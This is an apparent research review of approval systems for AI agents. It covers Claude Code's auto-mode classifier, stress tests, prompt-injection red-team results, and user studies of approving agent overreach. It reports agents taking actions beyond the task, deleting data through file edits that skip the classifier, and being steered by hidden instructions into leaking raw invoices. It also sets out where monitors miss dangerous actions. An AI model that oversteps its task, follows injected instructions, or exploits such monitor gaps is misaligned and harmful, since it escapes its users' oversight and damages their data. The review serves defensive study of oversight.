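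Another of the company's figures is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of recent sessions in one customer's own analysis included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, 10% of sessions with about 26 actions each would include a denial even if none of them contained a dangerous command.

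### A stress test with vague instructions

The first independent test had much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests like those from people who run servers and release software. Each request had a clear goal but left open which things the agent should touch, how far it should go or how risky the job was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decisions with the correct answers.

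Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

The classifier blocked about 30% of the dangerous actions it checked and about 32% of the safe ones. On these tasks it barely distinguished between the two, so making it stricter would mostly have blocked more of both.

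Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two test sets are very different. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and a person had recognized each of them as a problem. Ji and colleagues wrote deliberately ambiguous requests, which target the classifier's difficulty with consent, so their 81% is a poor estimate of what a typical developer would experience.

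The result is still relevant in practice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes vague instructions as common in operational work, and found that coding agents consistently overstepped when they received them. In such cases, the developer knows which servers they meant, but the model can't. But a prompt that shows only the final command is a bad way to get that knowledge. A question such as "Do you also want to delete the copies on the shared server?" would be easier to answer well.

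### Coverage matters as much as accuracy

The unreviewed edits put a limit on what a better classifier could achieve. If u is the share of dangerous actions that never reach the classifier and m is its miss rate on the rest, the whole system misses

u + (1 − u)m.

With m = 70.3% and a total of 81.0%, u is about 36%. Even with a perfect classifier, the system would have missed 36% of the dangerous actions in the stress test. A classifier that missed only 17% of the dangerous actions it received would have lowered the total to 47%. Sending every edit to the existing classifier would have lowered it only to about 70%.

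Auto mode is designed on the assumption that most danger comes through commands. In Ji and colleagues' stress test of an early version, agents often got the same effect as a command by editing a file, especially in cleanup tasks where the usual command-line tool was missing. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in those tasks. Being able to review an edit later helps little if another program acts on the file first. Anthropic has since added many rules, but most edits inside a project still skip the classifier.

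As with the setup script described earlier, the text of a command may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files before rebuilding a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code and its history.

The same paper compared auto mode with other approvers on two sets of tasks. Auto mode used Anthropic's rules, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the results are better evidence about the design than about the product as sold. In 682 tasks where an ordinary request could lead to harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. In 102 tasks where the harm lay inside a program that the command ran, 62.7% ended in harm with auto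 mode, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. The runs without approval used different agent software, which may account for some of these differences.

Showing the approver what a command would change worked better than making it stricter. In the second set of tasks, a stricter approver that read the whole conversation cut harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks in which the program was harmless. Wu and colleagues then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the approver what had changed. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the approver blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions.

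Trial runs of commands have limits too, because nobody can take back data that has left the machine. Wu and colleagues therefore switched off the network during the trial run. They did not consider attackers who know about the trial run and adapt to it.

They didn't test Auto-review, because its default sandbox would have kept the reviewer from seeing most of the harmful actions in their tasks. The sandbox stops an agent from sending files to a stranger, but the agent can still delete the developer's unsaved work within the project without the reviewer seeing the command. Auto mode's unreviewed edits leave a similar gap.

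### Deliberate attacks

Most of the agents' failures so far have happened without an attacker, but Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

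In the other test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against several models.

| Model and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode. The OpenAI rows are a better test of a reviewer. Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%, but roughly one in 17 attempts still succeeded.

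The table also doesn't rank the two companies fairly. Anthropic paid for the test, which used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs instead of either company's own. The companies' own connections might have had more safeguards. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. On the other hand, Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them harder for the newer Claude models to resist.

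Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts at the same attack probably have similar outcomes, so it may be more realistic to count 72 attacks than 720 attempts, which would raise the upper limit to about 4%. Someone who studied auto mode and kept adjusting an attack might do better than a fixed set of attacks.

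Both companies warn against relying on these systems alone. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated tools misled Auto-review into approving commands, and write that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security." They add that it isn't designed to catch a model that strategically hides its intentions. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and in its August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

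Anthropic itself advises using a fixed deny-rule for actions that must never happen. A developer can tell Claude Code "don't push" (don't send changes to the shared server), and the classifier will treat that as a reason to block. But the classifier has to find the instruction in the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop it when shortening the conversation in a long session. A deny-rule stays in the settings file, so shortening the conversation doesn't remove it.

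## An experiment with everyday users: three ways to approve an agent's actions

A developer can usually read the command that a coding agent wants to run, but agents that handle email, travel and shopping also work for people who have never written a program. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares three ways for such people to control what an agent does.

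### One day with an assistant

The 113 participants were US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, with an inbox and calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and the remaining travel plans in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those goals, which Yan calls overreach. As with the overeager coding agents, no attacker was involved.

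Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Full approval:** the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Filter:** a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, let through the actions that it judged to fit the task and sent the others to the participant. It could not refuse anything itself.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

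All three designs used the same prompt, which described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

| | Full approval | Filter | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than full approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the filter (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan gives no interval for the gap between full approval and the filter, but it is under six points and could easily be due to chance.

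Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions with full approval and 96.9% with the filter, and the rate was also high with standing rules. The rules saved about seven prompts compared with full approval but took time to set up. Overall, they saved 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

### The model caught everything, and people let half of it through

On this task, the filter's model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants. Participants approved 142 of the 308 overreach actions they saw, or 46.1%. In the notation of the worked example at the start, s was 100% and h was 54%.

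Participants with the filter blocked no more overreach than those under full approval, even though overreach made up 70% of their prompts instead of 39%. They also knew that they were prompted only in uncertain cases, and they spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8. This result doesn't contradict the research on the low-prevalence effect, because overreach was common in both designs. The descriptions were plain enough that participants probably noticed what the assistant was trying to do, and they seem to have decided that it was acceptable.

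Yan did not test having the software treat each escalation as a refusal, but the model's recorded decisions are enough to calculate the result. The software would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also three required actions that the model had escalated: the airport ride, the removal of a promotional email and the deletion of a duplicate itinerary.

| Per participant | Filter as tested | Every escalation refused (calculated) |
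|---|---|---|
| Overreach carried out | 3.2 | 0 |
| Required actions blocked | 0.3 | 3 |
| Prompts | 10 | 0 |

Human review therefore let through about 2.7 required actions and 3.2 overreach actions per person. If all mistakes of the same kind were equally harmful, refusing all the reviewed actions would be better whenever an overreach action is more than about four-fifths as bad as a blocked required one. In practice the harm varies a lot. A promotional email left in the inbox does no harm, but a missing airport ride could mean a missed flight.

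After a refusal, someone who wants the ride can also ask for it again or book it themselves, but few people would go back to request a lounge pass they had never mentioned. A design that refuses first and lets the user reopen the request might keep most of the protection while losing fewer of the actions users want, though this is a guess about behavior that Yan's study didn't measure.

### What the prompt leaves out

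People may make better decisions if the approval prompt reminds them what they originally asked for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who sees only the last step.

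Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests, somewhat more than the 46.1% of overreach that people using Yan's filter approved. Adding the exact details of the action to the prompt reduced approvals to 43.3%, and adding the original restriction and a log of earlier steps reduced them to 32.5%. A fourth version arranged the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, and volunteers approved 24.2%.

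The gain from that last step is uncertain (the adjusted difference ranges from 20 points fewer approvals to 4 points more), and the better prompts had drawbacks. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth version and 16 with the conventional prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. People might accept that for ten prompts a day, but with hundreds they would probably stop reading them.

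The same paper comes closest to testing a system that refuses instead of asking. Its monitoring program, which like FORGE traces where each file's contents came from, blocked any action that it classified as forbidden or could not assess. In 120 runs with an attack, one agent carried out forbidden actions 52 times when the software approved everything and six times when the monitor could block. The number of legitimate tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. But the monitor relied on a complete record of the agent's actions, and when the researchers removed part of it, the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks.

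### Why standing rules did worst

A standing rule protects the user only if it settles in advance whether the agent may act, and most of the participants' rules left that decision for later. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask me first" for all four categories.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and automatic rules let 15 through. Participants saw prompts for the other 199 and approved 133 of them (66.8%). So participants had approved about 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead.

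That approval rate is high partly because stricter participants didn't see some of the prompts. Those who chose "never" for private information, for instance, weren't asked about private messages. But this can't explain the whole difference. Of the 35 participants, 31 saw the prompt for the lounge pass, and 19 approved it. Even if the four who didn't see it had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% under full approval and 39% with the filter.

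Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. They felt about equally in control in all three designs, so their ratings don't support the possible explanation that writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, so that a prompt seemed like a formality.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable because the categories were so broad. Three of the four contained both required and overreach actions, so a firm rule would sometimes have been wrong. Someone who chose "never" throughout would have blocked all seven overreach actions but also six required ones, twice as many as the model escalated. The model could separate required actions from overreach more accurately because it was given the day's task, while the rules were based only on the type of action.

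The categories are only part of the explanation. Both private-information actions were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach. Only ten participants chose it, but participants had no way to know this in advance. In 22 cases, a participant gave the same firm answer to two example questions about a category, but in only 11 of those cases did they then set the matching rule.

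People also seem to like being asked to confirm an agent's work. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred to do so at points during a task instead of once at the end.

### Narrower rules

People give firmer answers to more specific questions. In the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, whose predictor was discussed earlier, participants answered "always share" 33.8% of the time on average and "never share" 10.7% of the time. Together, these settled answers made up 44.5% of the total, compared with 18.6% of the rules in Yan's study. Firm answers were not necessarily careful, since nine in ten participants shared unnecessary data in at least 15% of requests.

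*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, a system that offers permissions limited to a particular folder or recipient and asks the user again when the agent goes outside the limit. The 16 participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions when the permission was limited this way, and in 13.3% when it covered a whole tool. Each participant also wrote three limits in their own words, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48, and failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos".

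This suggests that ordinary language is not the obstacle. But most of these participants used AI agents every day, and they wrote each limit just before the task it applied to, while Yan's participants had to anticipate a whole day. People might write good limits for a task they are about to start and still choose "ask" for everything else.

A working product would also need a way to match tools to rules. Yan's study used categories checked by hand, but Yan separately built a language-model classifier to assign them. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on the classifier's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

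### Did people want the extra actions?

Yan defines overreach by the assigned task, and users may not share that definition. The approval rates for the seven actions differ widely.

| Action | Full approval | Filter | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
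| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Most people evidently regarded the call to the airport as good service. Excluding it raises the share of overreach blocked to 68% with full approval, 60% with the filter and about 45% with standing rules, so the ranking of the designs does not depend on that call. But the calculated benefit of refusing every escalation shrinks, because some of the blocked actions would have been welcome.

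Other approvals are harder to explain as real preferences. Before the simulated day, participants had said which kinds of action they would never want. Those with "ask" rules later saw 56 overreach actions that matched one of these "never" answers, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the specific case. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) found a similar gap between what people wrote themselves and what they accepted from an agent. In that study, 300 people drafted a message and then compared it with an agent's version. Harmful disclosures rose from 15.7% in their own drafts to 55.0% once they could favor the agent's.

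### How far the results carry

The model's perfect record comes from seven scripted actions and a single set of decisions. Yan generated those decisions before the study and used them for every participant. A model that missed a third of such actions would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. Claude Code's auto mode did far worse on the deliberately vague requests that Ji and colleagues wrote, and turning a filter's escalations into refusals does not stop overreach that the filter misses.

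The groups were also not fully randomized. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group only, to even out the group sizes. This probably did not cause the main result, because the gap was slightly larger among the 94 people from the first round. Among them, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than full approval (interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the filter (4.4 to 33.5), though only 16 of the 94 had used standing rules.

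Participants had no money or messages at risk, which may have made them more permissive than they would be at home. They were probably also more careful in some ways, because overreach was far more common than it is likely to be in ordinary use and the sessions, at about 11 minutes, were too short to cause much approval fatigue. The comparison between full approval and the filter could look quite different after a month, since full approval requires almost twice as many answers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500, but its results come from modeling, not from observing people.

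Yan's assistant also described its actions honestly. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 2.7% of those who saw a fixed disclaimer and 17.2% of those who got alerts that interrupted their work noticed a risk. Supervision worked better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), where people watched an agent use websites designed to manipulate customers. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent, often because they ended the whole task as soon as it did something unexpected.
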